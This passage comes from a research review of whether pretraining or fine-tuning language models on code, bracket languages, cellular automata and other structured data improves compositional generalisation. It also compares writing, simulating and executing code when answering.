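Yu and colleagues divided about 36,000 Python solutions into ten categories by the main computation in each. The categories include number theory, sorting, string processing and *dynamic programming*, which solves a problem by storing the answers to smaller versions of it and building on them. Another category, implementation and utilities, contains more direct code. One AI system assigned the labels and another reviewed some of them. The researchers fine-tuned six models on 1,706 examples from each category and tested them on eleven tasks.

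The best category depended on both the model and the test. The table shows the change in percentage points from each model's score before fine-tuning, averaged over three runs.

| Model and test | Implementation and utilities | Dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, medium-difficulty MATH | +7.6 | −2.9 |
| Llama-3.1, hard MATH | −1.1 | +1.5 |
| Llama-3.2, medium-difficulty MATH | −1.9 | +1.9 |

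Changing either the test or the model reverses the order. However, the medium test has only 105 questions, so a 1.9-point change is two questions. The changes on the 262-question hard test are three or four questions. Yu and colleagues report no significance tests and do not show how much the three runs differed. Only the 7.6-point gain, about eight questions, is at all large, and some large changes will occur by chance across 660 combinations of model, category and task.

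Results on question answering were more consistent. The average score rose in all sixty combinations of model and category, and within each model the best and worst categories differed by no more than 1.1 points. Implementation and utilities came first or tied for first in four of the six models. The gain seems to come from something all the categories share, because the choice of category would probably matter more if models were learning particular ways of combining computations.

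The gains could come from structure or from the fine-tuning itself, because the study has no model fine-tuned on an equal amount of ordinary text. Brief training on clear, correct answers might make any model better at answering in the required form. The gains were also uneven across tasks. In an audit of a single run, with two of the five question-answering tests left out, the average rose in only 45 of the 60 cases.

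The form of a model's answers can easily affect its score on GSM8K. In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each of the six models separately on five mixtures of categories. With answers limited to 256 tokens, 16 of the 30 resulting models beat their starting models, but only six did with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The longer limit raised the starting version of Qwen2.5 from 76.3% to 91.1%, and a gain of 9.9 points from one mixture became a loss of 2.0. The fine-tuned models wrote shorter answers on average, so much of their apparent improvement in arithmetic probably came from finishing within the limit.

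Combining the best categories did not reliably help either. For each of the six models, the researchers mixed the three categories with the highest overall scores and compared the result with an equally large sample from all ten categories. The selected categories did better in only one model. The rankings of individual categories were therefore a poor guide to which would work well together, possibly because many of those rankings were due to chance.

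### Explaining in English what programs do

*CodeIO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turned ordinary code into exercises that include the results of running the program, which most source files leave out. Given a program, the model must either predict the output for a given input or find an input that would produce a given output. It explains its reasoning in English and does not write code.

For the function `twice` and the input JUMP, the model might write that the function repeats the sequence, so the result is JUMP JUMP. Given the output WALK WALK, it would have to reason backwards to the input WALK. Running the program then shows whether the answer is correct.

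According to *CodeIO*, its method exposes models to "universal reasoning primitives", such as planning the flow of a procedure and searching through possible states. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes the method as separating such skills from the syntax of code. If so, a model could use what it learns from programs without writing anything like code, as the code hypothesis requires.

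However, the design adds both the results of running programs and long English explanations written by another language model. A student model may therefore learn how its teacher explains things as well as how programs behave. To isolate the contribution of the programs, researchers would need similar explanations of problems that involve no code for comparison.

Li and colleagues trained models first on these exercises and then on general instructions. This order always worked better than mixing the two. Aryabumi and colleagues similarly found that code helped more when text followed it, but they studied pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

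A correct output also doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. A later method, ExecVerify, gives a model extra reward for predicting which statement runs next and what value each variable holds. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* points out that ExecVerify scores these predictions separately, so a model can still earn reward for steps that contradict one another. Consistency between steps matters for compositional generalisation because each step has to use the result of the previous one.

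### From single operations to sequences, and from formal tasks to stories

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested recombination more directly, using tasks about *data structures*, the standard ways programs organise information. The prompts describe operations on a structure in English and in simple formal notation, and the model answers with the structure's final state.

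For example, a model might start with the list [1, 2, 3] and have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, then insert 5 at position 1. Positions count from zero, so the list changes as follows:

$$[1,2,3]\rightarrow[1,2,4,3]\rightarrow[2,4,3]\rightarrow[2,5,4,3]$$

One group of models was trained only on single operations, and another on sequences of operations. Training rewarded only correct final answers. A model trained on inserting and deleting separately faces a new combination of familiar parts when it has to do both in sequence.

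Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. This pattern held for three models from different families. The difference was greatest in a task that required splitting a list into parts, summarising each part and merging the summaries. Models trained on single operations carried out each step almost perfectly, but their performance on the whole task fell to nearly zero as the lists grew longer.

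He and colleagues explain part of this mathematically. Let ε be the error rate on single operations, and *T* the number of operations in a sequence. Under certain assumptions, the probability of a wrong final answer is at most

$$C_T\,\varepsilon$$

The factor $C_T$ depends on how well practice with single operations covers the situations that arise during a sequence. At best it equals *T*, the number of operations, so a 1% error rate per operation limits the error rate of a 20-operation sequence to 20%. If some situations are common in sequences but rare in the practice data, $C_T$ is larger and the guarantee is weaker. When a task has branches, single-operation practice may leave out some of the necessary decisions, and then even perfect accuracy on single operations doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy on the full task.

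This suggests that a large collection of simple, isolated functions would teach composition poorly, and that programs that pass one function's result to another should teach it better. But the experiment did not train models on programs, so this is only an inference about code data.

The researchers also reworded some of the formal tasks in everyday language. Building a *binary search tree*, which stores items in order by branching left or right at each one, became a story about patients booking clinic appointments. A task about connecting points in a network became a story about spaceships travelling through tunnels between planets. Models trained on the formal versions improved only modestly on these stories.

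That result bears on whether skills from a formal domain carry over to natural language, though it is far from decisive. The models trained for only 30 steps, with 128 problems in each, on a narrow range of tasks. The stories also required them to recognise which formal problem they were facing, a skill they had not practised. Pretraining on code is far longer and more varied, and includes comments that connect programs with English. Still, training made the models better at the underlying operations, and this gave them only limited help when the wording changed. An improvement on formal outputs such as COGS-vf may have similar limits.

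### Whether structure is the active ingredient

Almost every one of these studies uses "structure" to mean something different. For Zhao and colleagues it is the organisation of a worked solution, for Waheed and colleagues it includes spacing and syntax, and for Twist and colleagues it is mainly the number of branches. The code hypothesis is about nesting and the reuse of parts, so even a large, reliable gain from clearer layout or a moderate number of branches would not confirm it.

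Evidence from reasoning benchmarks suggests that code does not need to run, or even follow the rules of a real programming language, since pseudocode often works as well. It also suggests that adding pure code does not improve reasoning in general, at least when the training data already includes mixed code and text. Some kind of explicit organisation probably helps, but it seems to help most when the organised material is similar to the test, as in the mathematical scaffolds.

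These experiments do not show whether structure in code improves compositional generalisation. The one study that tested recombination varied whether models were trained on parts or sequences, and it used no code. Petty and colleagues tested held-out combinations after pretraining on code, but they varied only the amount of code.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by rewriting programs so that they compute the same results without nested calls. For example, they could replace

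```python
twice(jump + twice(walk))
```

with

```python
a = twice(walk)
b = jump + a
twice(b)
```

Both versions reuse the same function and give the same answer, but only the first puts one call inside another. If nesting in code is what helps, models pretrained on the first kind of program should do better on deeper nesting in COGS-vf than models pretrained on the second, but differ little on lexical items. If both kinds help equally, reuse or familiarity with formal notation would be a better explanation. Also testing the models on English Passivization would show whether any advantage extends to ordinary sentences.

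## Pretraining on formal languages and other abstract data

If models learn something general from the structure of code, they should also learn it from data that has structure but no meaning. A string of brackets contains no comments, arithmetic, facts or English words, so none of these could explain a benefit from training on it. If a model learns English faster after training on brackets, its weights must contain something useful for both, which is the kind of transfer the code hypothesis depends on.

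A *Dyck language* consists of all strings of correctly nested brackets. This table follows a model through `( [ ] { } )`.

| Read so far | Still open | The only bracket that can close next |
|---|---|---|
| `( [` | `( [` | `]` |
| `( [ ]` | `(` | `)` |
| `( [ ] {` | `( {` | `}` |
| `( [ ] { }` | `(` | `)` |

The program that generates the strings opens brackets at random, so no model can predict when a new one will appear. But a model can always tell which bracket would close next if it keeps a list of the open ones, adding each new bracket to the end and removing the last one when it closes. Some sentences require similar tracking. In "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", "hit" goes with the girl, "kissed" with the boy and "moved" with the man, so the verbs match the nouns in reverse order.

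### Java, music and brackets before Spanish

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, tested this idea on recurrent networks. They trained each network on a single source, such as Java with the comments removed or piano music written as symbols, then froze the recurrent weights and trained only the word vectors on Spanish. The network could learn Spanish words, but it had to connect them using what it had learned from its original source. The source and Spanish vocabularies shared no tokens.

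Two of the sources were artificial and consisted of pairs of matching numbers. In one, the pairs nested like brackets (3 8 8 3), and in the other, they could cross (3 8 3 8).

The researchers measured *perplexity*, which for a text of *N* tokens is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

A model with a perplexity of 100 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

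| First training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, with Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested pairs | 171 |
| Crossing pairs | 170 |
| Java | 139 |
| Turkish | 118 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

All the structured data did far better than random words, so the networks had learned something from Java, and even from music, that helped them predict Spanish. Human languages were more useful, and even Turkish, which had the worst result of the eleven foreign languages, was well ahead of Java.

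Nesting made no difference, which fits poorly with the idea that code helps by teaching hierarchy. But the comparison slightly favoured the crossing pairs. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky took the distances between matching numbers in those pairs from an analysis of Spanish sentences, so the pairs carried some information about Spanish that the nested ones lacked.

### Nested and crossing brackets

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, corrected this imbalance by giving both kinds of bracket the same distances. They also switched to transformers and let all the weights change in the second stage. After a billion tokens of artificial data, each model trained on Wikipedia articles in English, Japanese or Basque. In all three languages, crossing brackets gave the lowest perplexity, followed by nested brackets, then repeated blocks of random tokens, then random tokens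 alone. Perplexity fell by about five points on average when just 1% of the brackets in the nested data were made to cross.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, call such a first stage *pre-pretraining*. They proposed that the best data for it should have hierarchical structure and also follow a rule that transformers can learn reliably. Crossing brackets have a simple rule. For each kind of bracket *k*, count how many are still open after position *i*:

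$$d_k(i)=\text{opened}_k(i)-\text{closed}_k(i)$$

A string is valid if no count falls below zero and every count ends at zero. Checking that brackets are nested takes more than these counts, because `( [ ) ]` passes the test for both kinds of bracket but is not correctly nested. Earlier work had suggested that transformers are more likely to apply a rule correctly to strings longer than those in training when the rule needs only such counts.

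The researchers tried four artificial languages on models with 160 million parameters, which then trained on 665 million tokens of web text.

| Language | Example | Effect on the loss for web text |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets | `( [ ) { ] }` | Best, after about 30 million tokens |
| Nested brackets of many kinds | `( [ { } ] )` | Second best, after about twice as many |
| Nested brackets of one kind | `( ( ) ( ) )` | Some benefit |
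| Copying | `1 2 3 1 2 3` | No benefit |

Pre-pretraining on random strings made the loss worse, so not every first stage helps. Hu and colleagues also made imitations of the crossing brackets that kept the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples but dropped the matching rule. None helped as much as the original bracket data. The benefit began to shrink when pre-pretraining continued past a certain point.

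All four languages, including copying, improved accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar test in which a model should assign a higher probability to "Only Bill would ever complain" than to "Even Bill would ever complain". A first stage of ordinary web text did not improve accuracy. The benefit varied across BLiMP, and on some parts the models without pre-pretraining did better than those trained on crossing brackets.

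The two groups interpret crossing brackets differently. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky regard them as data without recursion, and conclude that nesting is not necessarily the most useful structure. Hu and colleagues count them as hierarchical because each kind of bracket, taken alone, is correctly nested. In program code, brackets always nest, but the links between names can cross:

```python
width = 3
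height = 2
print(width)
print(height)
```

The link between the two uses of `width` crosses the link between the two uses of `height`, so the advantage of crossing brackets is not evidence against code. It does suggest that structures other than nested calls are also worth studying.

In a larger test, a model with one billion parameters trained on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. A model that started with crossing brackets reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens, counting the brackets, which is a saving of

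$$1-\frac{1.10}{1.63}=33\%$$

Both models trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, whereas a common guideline is about 20. The experiment therefore shows that brackets help early in training, but not that a fully trained model would keep the advantage.

### Sorting, removing duplicates and cellular automata

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used brackets as well as abstract data that doesn't resemble the grammar of a language, such as simple operations on random sequences (sorting, reversing and removing duplicates). They trained small two-layer transformers first on one kind of abstract data and then on a practical skill. In the retrieval test, the model reads 30 pairs of symbols and must recall the partner of one symbol. Accuracy rose from 10% to 98% when the model had first trained on nested brackets.

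Shuffling the tokens within each sequence of the best first-stage data removed the benefit, so the benefit depended on token order. But the retrieval task did not test composition, because each item required only a single lookup and the test items were a random sample of the same kind as the training items.

Different data helped with different skills. For example, data from a simple *cellular automaton* helped most with adding numbers written backwards. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update at each step according to their neighbours' states.

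The researchers then trained larger models first on sorting, removing duplicates, or merging two sequences without repeats, and then on real text, code or mathematics. The table shows how much of the real data these models needed to match a model trained only on the real data.

| Real data | Full amount | Share needed | Abstract data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 655 million tokens | 55% | 2.1 million tokens |
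| Python code with comments | 1 billion | 67% | 2.1 million |
| Mathematics problems | 1.6 billion | 86% | 10.4 million |

Each abstract token replaced about 140 tokens of web text. This ratio can't hold for long as the amount of abstract data grows, since adding more did not always help. Abstract data also improved models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

For Python, the first stage saved a third of the code, so models apparently learn some of the skills that sorting and merging teach only slowly from code. If code taught those skills quickly, the first stage should have saved little.

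*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains models on sequences of 12 by 12 grids. A small neural network with random weights determines how each cell changes, and every sequence comes from a different network. To predict the next grid, the model must work out the rule from the earlier grids in the same sequence rather than rely on memory, as with Lake and Baroni's miniature languages.

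Models of up to three billion parameters that first trained on 164 million tokens of this data ended with up to 6% lower perplexity on educational web text than the ordinary model, and reached its final perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. Training first on automaton data also worked better than training first on nested brackets or, more surprisingly, on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Accuracy on school word problems, with 32 attempts per problem, rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%, while accuracy on a selection of BigBench tasks, with four attempts, rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. The improvement in writing code was not statistically significant.

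Complex automata that were hard to compress worked best for web text, whereas code benefited more from simpler ones. Lee and colleagues note that code is more compressible than web text, and suggest matching the complexity of the abstract data to that of the real data. If they are right, no single kind of structure is best for everything a model has to learn.

### How long the advantage lasts

Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, had Claude Sonnet 4 design the abstract data by repeatedly rewriting a Python program that generates sequences of symbols. After each revision, the researchers trained a small network on the new sequences, fine-tuned it on real data, and kept the revision if perplexity did not get worse. For comparison, they wrote their own program with 28 rules from earlier research, including nested brackets, sorting and SCAN-style commands such as "twice" and "around".

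The programs found by this search gave lower perplexity than the hand-written program and every other source of abstract data. Their lead was 0.78 to 1.55 points after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, but only 0.06 to 0.14 after 20,000. A network trained first on these programs needed 57% as many steps as a network with no first stage to reach the 2,000-step result, and 83% as many to reach the 10,000-step result. On one collection of Python code, it had no advantage after 10,000 steps, with a perplexity of 3.207 compared with 3.204 for no first stage. The hand-written program (3.298) and the generators from Jiang and colleagues (3.388) were both worse than no first stage.

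These networks had only 690,000 parameters, far fewer than the smallest practical language models, and the results may not hold at larger scales. Lee and colleagues found, by contrast, that their three-billion-parameter model's advantage in training speed grew over 98 billion tokens of web text, while its lead in perplexity stayed about the same.

Models improve more and more slowly as they train, so a steady lead in perplexity can look like a growing lead in speed. An ordinary model might close a 1% gap within minutes early in training but need billions of tokens to close the same gap near the end. A small difference between two models can therefore look large when it is measured in tokens saved.

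Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, also found a small but lasting difference. They trained models with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of text, roughly 400 per parameter. The model that had started with a mixture of nested and crossing brackets reached a perplexity of 11.07, 1% lower than the 11.18 of the model without pre-pretraining.

### Gains that perplexity does not show

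Cheng and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test logical derivations. Given "P implies Q" and "P", for example, the model must write the next step, "Q". They built longer derivations from 247 such patterns and randomly renamed the symbols, so that the model had to follow how each symbol was used rather than rely on its name.

This model also finished with a perplexity of 11.07, but it did much better than the others on 17 tasks involving word forms, reading, string operations and combinations of skills.

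| First stage | Mean accuracy on 17 tasks |
|---|---|
| Logical derivations | 87.4% |
| Nested and crossing brackets | 80.3% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Sorting, merging and removing duplicates | 76.8% |

It also needed 36 billion fewer tokens of text to reach 80% accuracy than the model with no first stage. On the tasks that the researchers call compositional, it led the next best model by five to seven points. However, the models trained on ordinary web text, and nothing ensured that the combinations in these tasks were new to them.

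The comparison may also favour logic. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with pre-pretraining had reached 80%, which would exclude any task that only the ordinary model did well on. They used about 2.5 billion tokens of each kind of abstract data, although Hu and colleagues had found that crossing brackets worked best with about 30 million and that longer training reduced the benefit. The bracket models may therefore have been trained on far too much bracket data. Each result comes from a single training run.

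Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, repeated their runs with different random seeds and used a more closely matched control. They trained their models on operations on a *stack*, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. After "add A, add B, remove, add C", the stack contains A and C. In a *queue*, where the oldest item is removed first, the same instructions leave B and C.

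After training on text, models first trained with the stack scored up to 3.9 F1 points higher (out of 100) on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. The gains came mostly on questions where each fact leads to the next, such as "Where was the wife of the book's author born?" There was no clear benefit on questions that compare separate facts. Models first trained with a queue did worse than those trained only on text. All the models predicted text about equally well, so perplexity would not have revealed these differences.

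Practice with the stack also helped most when it came before the training on text. It helped less when the researchers inserted it partway through, and did not help on average when it came at the end. Early practice seems to change how a model learns from later training.

These results show that abstract data can improve multi-step reasoning in English, not just speed up training. But the researchers fine-tuned each model on 20,000 questions of the same type before testing it, and did not hold out particular combinations of facts or relations. The models may have become better at following a chain of steps without becoming better at combining known parts in new ways.

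### Which layers carry the transfer

To find out whether the benefit of pretraining on abstract data comes from a transformer's attention layers or its MLP layers, researchers keep some of the pretrained weights and reset the others to random values before training on real data.

Jiang and colleagues found that the best parts of the model to keep depended on the real data. For pure Java code, keeping only the attention layers worked best. For ordinary text, keeping only the MLP layers worked better, and reduced the share of web text that a model needed from 55% to 42%. Keeping everything worked best for code with comments and for mathematics problems written in words.

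Lee and colleagues agree about code but not about text. They found that resetting the attention layers did the most damage for both web text and Python, and that keeping the MLP layers made the model worse at predicting web text. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026), in which models trained on music before language, also attributes the transfer to the attention weights.

The type of abstract data could explain the disagreement. An MLP layer trained on cellular automata may store facts about which patterns of cells are common, and these are useless for English. Training on tasks such as sorting and removing duplicates may produce something more general, although Jiang and colleagues do not know what. They were puzzled that MLP layers trained on abstract data helped with text at all, since researchers usually associate MLP layers with factual knowledge, which such data cannot supply.

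A separate experiment combined the attention layers of a model trained to remove duplicates with the MLP layers of one trained on a cellular automaton. The combined model averaged 89.3% on four tasks involving retrieval, addition and sorting, while the best model from a single source averaged 80.6%. At least in small models, the two kinds of layer can evidently learn different skills that work together.

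Hu and colleagues examined *attention heads*, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They trained a model on crossing brackets and identified the half of its heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole model on text and disabled the other half. The model predicted text better with the remaining heads than with a random half, and much better than with the half that had mattered least for brackets, so it was still using its bracket heads for language. This experiment cannot settle the dispute over MLP layers because it disabled only attention heads.

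Lee and colleagues looked for *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Such a head could help a model find the value last assigned to a variable. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many heads with this matching behaviour as untrained models. Untrained models are a weak baseline because they have such heads only by chance, and copying earlier tokens is only a small part of composition.

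Abstract data might also help simply by giving the weights a better scale for further training. Jiang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the trained weights, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement, and Shinnick and colleagues did the same. Performance dropped sharply both times, although some of the benefit of the stack remained. The arrangement therefore matters, and better scaling explains only part of the gain.

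### Practice with transforming sentences

Nearly all of this research measures loss, training speed, grammar or reasoning. Petty and Linzen worked on both the earlier COGS experiments with code and the study of crossing brackets, but the bracket study tested grammar and the recall of repeated lists and did not test held-out combinations.

*Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) pretrains a transformer to perform a wide range of artificial operations on *syntax trees*, diagrams of how the parts of a sentence fit together. During pretraining, the model receives a description of each operation. Real tasks come without one, so the researchers replace the description with adjustable vectors and fine-tune the model on examples of the task.

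The method builds on SIP, by Lindemann, Koller and Titov, in which a transformer learns to imitate simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and write out another string. Moving from strings to trees should matter for structural generalisation because a tree marks each phrase as a unit. In English Passivization, for example, a model has to move a phrase like "her walruses above my unicorns" as a whole.

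This training is much closer to the final task than training on brackets or program code. Success would show that a model can learn a general skill of rearranging phrases, but not that ordinary code teaches that skill.

Researchers could test whether abstract data improves recombination by pretraining models on cellular automata before text, then evaluating them on COGS-vf and English Passivization. Automata contain no brackets, function calls or argument names, so a gain on COGS-vf could not come from practice with code-like notation. A gain on both tests would be strong evidence that structure alone improves composition. Such a gain is far from guaranteed, since pretraining on protein sequences, which also have structure, mostly lowered scores on SCAN and COGS in Orhan's experiments.

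### What ordinary code adds

The 2020 study is still the best direct comparison between code and abstract data. Networks pretrained on Java reached a perplexity of 139 on Spanish, compared with about 170 for those pretrained on either kind of matching pairs, even though the Java networks saw only 9.5 million tokens and the others saw 100 million. Java evidently contains something useful for language that simple pairing lacks.

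Papadimitriou and Jurafsky did not test why Java helped more than brackets. The reason may be that code is more varied. A few lines of Python can generate endless brackets, and once a model has learned the matching rule it has little left to learn from them. Programs keep introducing new functions, and they combine nested brackets with names that link distant lines. Automata with a different rule for every sequence, or logical derivations with renamed symbols, might close the gap with Java, but the later studies mostly compared abstract data with text or with other abstract data. None of the comparisons described here uses code and these richer sources in the same role.

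Gu and colleagues found some evidence that general structure matters more than subject matter. They repeated their search on a block-stacking task but hid the task from Claude, which saw only its own programs and their scores. Claude wrote no rules about planning, yet networks trained on the resulting data solved 19.6% of the problems, close to the 21.6% solved when Claude could see the task. But results varied so much between runs that a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

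The timing of these effects suggests that code does more than provide a useful starting point. Practice with a stack did not help when it came after training on text, but code in the final phase of pretraining improved reasoning in Aryabumi and colleagues' experiments. The late code must therefore have helped in some other way, perhaps by providing worked procedures or refreshing knowledge the model already had. We cannot tell from their benchmarks whether it also improved composition.

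## Writing code to answer, as distinct from learning from code

Code can help a language model when it answers as well as when it trains. In SCAN, a model could answer "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP, or it could write `twice(jump)` and leave an interpreter to produce the actions. If the second method scores better, the reason may be that the model finds a programming language easier to write than the notation it would otherwise use, an effect of *representation*. It may also be that the interpreter carries out steps the model would have got wrong, an effect of *execution*.

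Both effects can raise scores on new combinations without changing the model's weights, whereas the code hypothesis is about how training changes those weights. Comparing two ways of answering with one model does not test that hypothesis, but it can show how much of an apparent gain in composition comes from the way of answering rather than from training.

### Python in place of a specialised notation

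Semantic parsers have traditionally translated sentences into notations designed for a single subject. Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Code to Improve In-context Learning for Semantic Parsing*, had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) write Python instead. One of their questions is "How high is the highest point in the largest state?" In FunQL, a notation for questions about geography, it becomes

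```
answer(elevation_1(highest(place(loc_2(largest(state(all)))))))
```

and in Python (slightly simplified)

```python
biggest = max(states, key=lambda state: state.size)
answer = biggest.high_point.elevation
```

The first line of Python picks the state with the greatest size, and the second looks up the height of its highest point.

Each prompt contained ten worked examples. Some prompts also described the available objects and operations, including, for example, that a state has a size. The researchers ran every program and counted it as correct if it returned the right result. Besides GeoQuery, they used requests to a calendar assistant and questions about people in a social network. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

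| Test | Specialised notation | Specialised, with description | Python | Python, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, random split | 37.6 | 61.0 | 72.6 | 84.4 |
| GeoQuery, template | 34.2 | 41.5 | 54.6 | 84.4 |
| GeoQuery, length | 31.0 | 39.4 | 57.3 | 80.7 |
| Calendar, random split | 42.9 | 40.7 | 58.0 | 69.2 |
| Calendar, new combinations | 7.3 | 20.7 | 28.0 | 66.7 |
| Social network, random split | 34.0 | 38.8 | 62.8 | 64.5 |
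| Social network, template | 23.1 | 23.2 | 69.2 | 72.9 |

In many cases the model must have understood how the parts of a question fitted together but been unable to write this down in the specialised notation. Python's lead can't come from a better grasp of English, because the same model answered the same questions in both notations, or from execution, because the computer ran the programs in both.

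With the description in the prompt, Python helped most on new combinations. On the calendar, it added 46.0 points on the compositional test and 28.5 on the random split. On the social network, it added 49.7 points on the compositional test and 25.7 on the random split. The code hypothesis predicts the same pattern for models trained on code, but these gains involved no training. So when the outputs are formal expressions, a larger gain on new combinations is not enough to confirm the hypothesis.

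Without the description, GeoQuery shows the opposite pattern, with Python ahead of FunQL by 35.0 points on the random split and 20.4 on the template split. Ten examples cannot show every operation, so some failures probably came from missing vocabulary. A bare list of the operations raised Python's score on the template split from 54.6% to 83.0%. A similar list did not help FunQL, whose score fell from 34.2% to 31.8%.

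Bogin and colleagues also tested which features of Python mattered. Its popularity does not seem to matter, since Scala did best on most of the tests despite making up only 0.1% of a large collection of public code, compared with 2.5% for Python and 19.6% for JavaScript. OpenAI has not published what its models trained on, so these shares are only a rough guide. Shortening the social network's notation by 42% also made little difference. But a rare calendar notation written as ordinary function calls reached 63.9% on the new combinations, close to Scala's 72.4%, when the prompt described its operations. Resemblance to code in general seems to matter more than practice with one language.

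Python also lets a model store an intermediate result under a name, such as `biggest`, whereas the FunQL version nests seven calls. When Bogin and colleagues rewrote each example program as a single line, accuracy hardly changed on GeoQuery, but it fell from 70.0% to 60.4% on the new calendar combinations and from 72.9% to 57.6% on the social network's template split. Part of Python's advantage therefore came from avoiding deep nesting, which fits poorly with the idea that code is useful because it gives models practice at nesting.

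These results make it more plausible that format explains the gain Petty and colleagues found on COGS-vf, where the logical forms look like function calls. Changing the notation moved ChatGPT's scores by tens of points, and the gain on COGS-vf was only four or five. However, Petty and colleagues' models were fine-tuned on thousands of examples of the notation, while ChatGPT had ten, so prior familiarity with it should have mattered less for them. GeoQuery is also an old public dataset, and Bogin and colleagues leave open how much of ChatGPT's success came from memorisation.

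### The program and the computer that runs it

A model that has to multiply two long numbers can work through the multiplication in English, or it can write `a * b` and have Python calculate the product. The second method changes both how the problem is represented and what carries out the calculation. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) added an intermediate method in which the model writes the program and then works out the output itself.

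| Method | What the model writes | What carries out the steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Reasoning in English, with no code | The model | 17.21% |
| Simulated code | A Python program, then an account of running it | The model | 17.37% |
| Executed code | The same Python program | Python | 48.84% |

The first two methods differ in representation, and the last two in whether the code is run. The tests covered 40 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, searching strings and finding routes through networks. Six models answered 1,113 problems three times each. Writing code without running it made a difference of 0.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61. Running the code added 31.47 points, with an interval from 29.20 to 33.71.

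Because the second and third methods share a program, the researchers could see where the simulation went wrong. In 33.08% of cases Python gave the right answer and the model's own simulation did not. The reverse happened in only 1.61%. These figures account for the simulated score exactly:

$$48.84-33.08+1.61=17.37$$

When a program was correct, the models failed to carry out its steps about two thirds of the time (33.08 out of 48.84). This is a failure of multi-step reasoning more than of composition.

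This does not contradict Bogin's results, in which representation mattered a great deal, because those experiments compared Python with a notation the model barely knew, whereas the comparison here is with English. Models write both Python and English fluently, so neither has an advantage as a format. A program such as `a * b` also cannot help much with a multiplication that the model must still do by itself.

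Two details weaken the comparison. Ten of the 40 tasks, containing 106 problems in total, scored zero under all three methods. This is odd for executed programs, since the ten include standard sorting tasks, and the required answer format or the scoring may be at fault. Tong and colleagues also chose only tasks with a definite answer that a program can compute, which is where an interpreter should help most. Their result does not extend to interpreting an ambiguous sentence or rewriting a sentence in the passive.

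The six models in the main experiment, among them GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are much weaker than the best models of 2026. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 scored 42.57% in prose, 41.43% with simulated code and 54.01% with executed code, so the benefit of running the program over simulating it shrank to about 13 points. That figure may be too high, because the scores exclude answers that the software could not read, which removed 26 of the 350 executed answers and none of the others. If those 26 count as wrong, the benefit is 8.6 points.

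The same problem makes the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 nearly useless as evidence about the effect of representation. Its published score rises from 52.73% in prose to 73.42% with simulated code, but the first figure covers 330 answers and the second only 158. The number of correct answers fell from 174 to 116.

Models can also learn to simulate programs better. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) first trains models on step-by-step explanations of real program runs, then uses reinforcement learning on predicting outputs, much as CodeIO does. The trained models can simulate programs they wrote. The gap between simulation and execution therefore depends on the model, and further training can narrow it.

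### Programs that call language models

A program can call a language model for steps that Python can't do itself, such as telling whether the answer to a question is a person or a place. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built a general system of this kind in *Recursive Language Models*. It stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session and gives the main model little more than the text's length. The model then writes code that inspects the text, splits it and sends pieces to other model calls, often inside a loop. The code stores the results in further variables, so the main model never has to read everything.

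In the tests, the system used GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5-mini for the calls. One test, OOLONG-Pairs, asks for all pairs of users whose questions meet certain conditions. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text directly, 43.9 when it could write Python but not call other models, and 58.0 when it could do both. On OOLONG, which asks how often different types of question occur, Python alone lowered the score from 44.0 to 36.0, while Python with model calls raised it to 56.0. Code alone therefore produced part of the gain on OOLONG-Pairs, but on OOLONG it helped only when combined with calls to a model that could read the text.

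When the calls could make further calls, the score on OOLONG-Pairs rose as high as 76.0. However, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, found that deeper recursion could produce redundant calls and badly formed output.

Nobody had trained GPT-5 to use this system. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to use it on short tasks, then tested the model on versions 2 to 64 times longer. They call this kind of software around a model a *harness*, because it controls what each model call receives.

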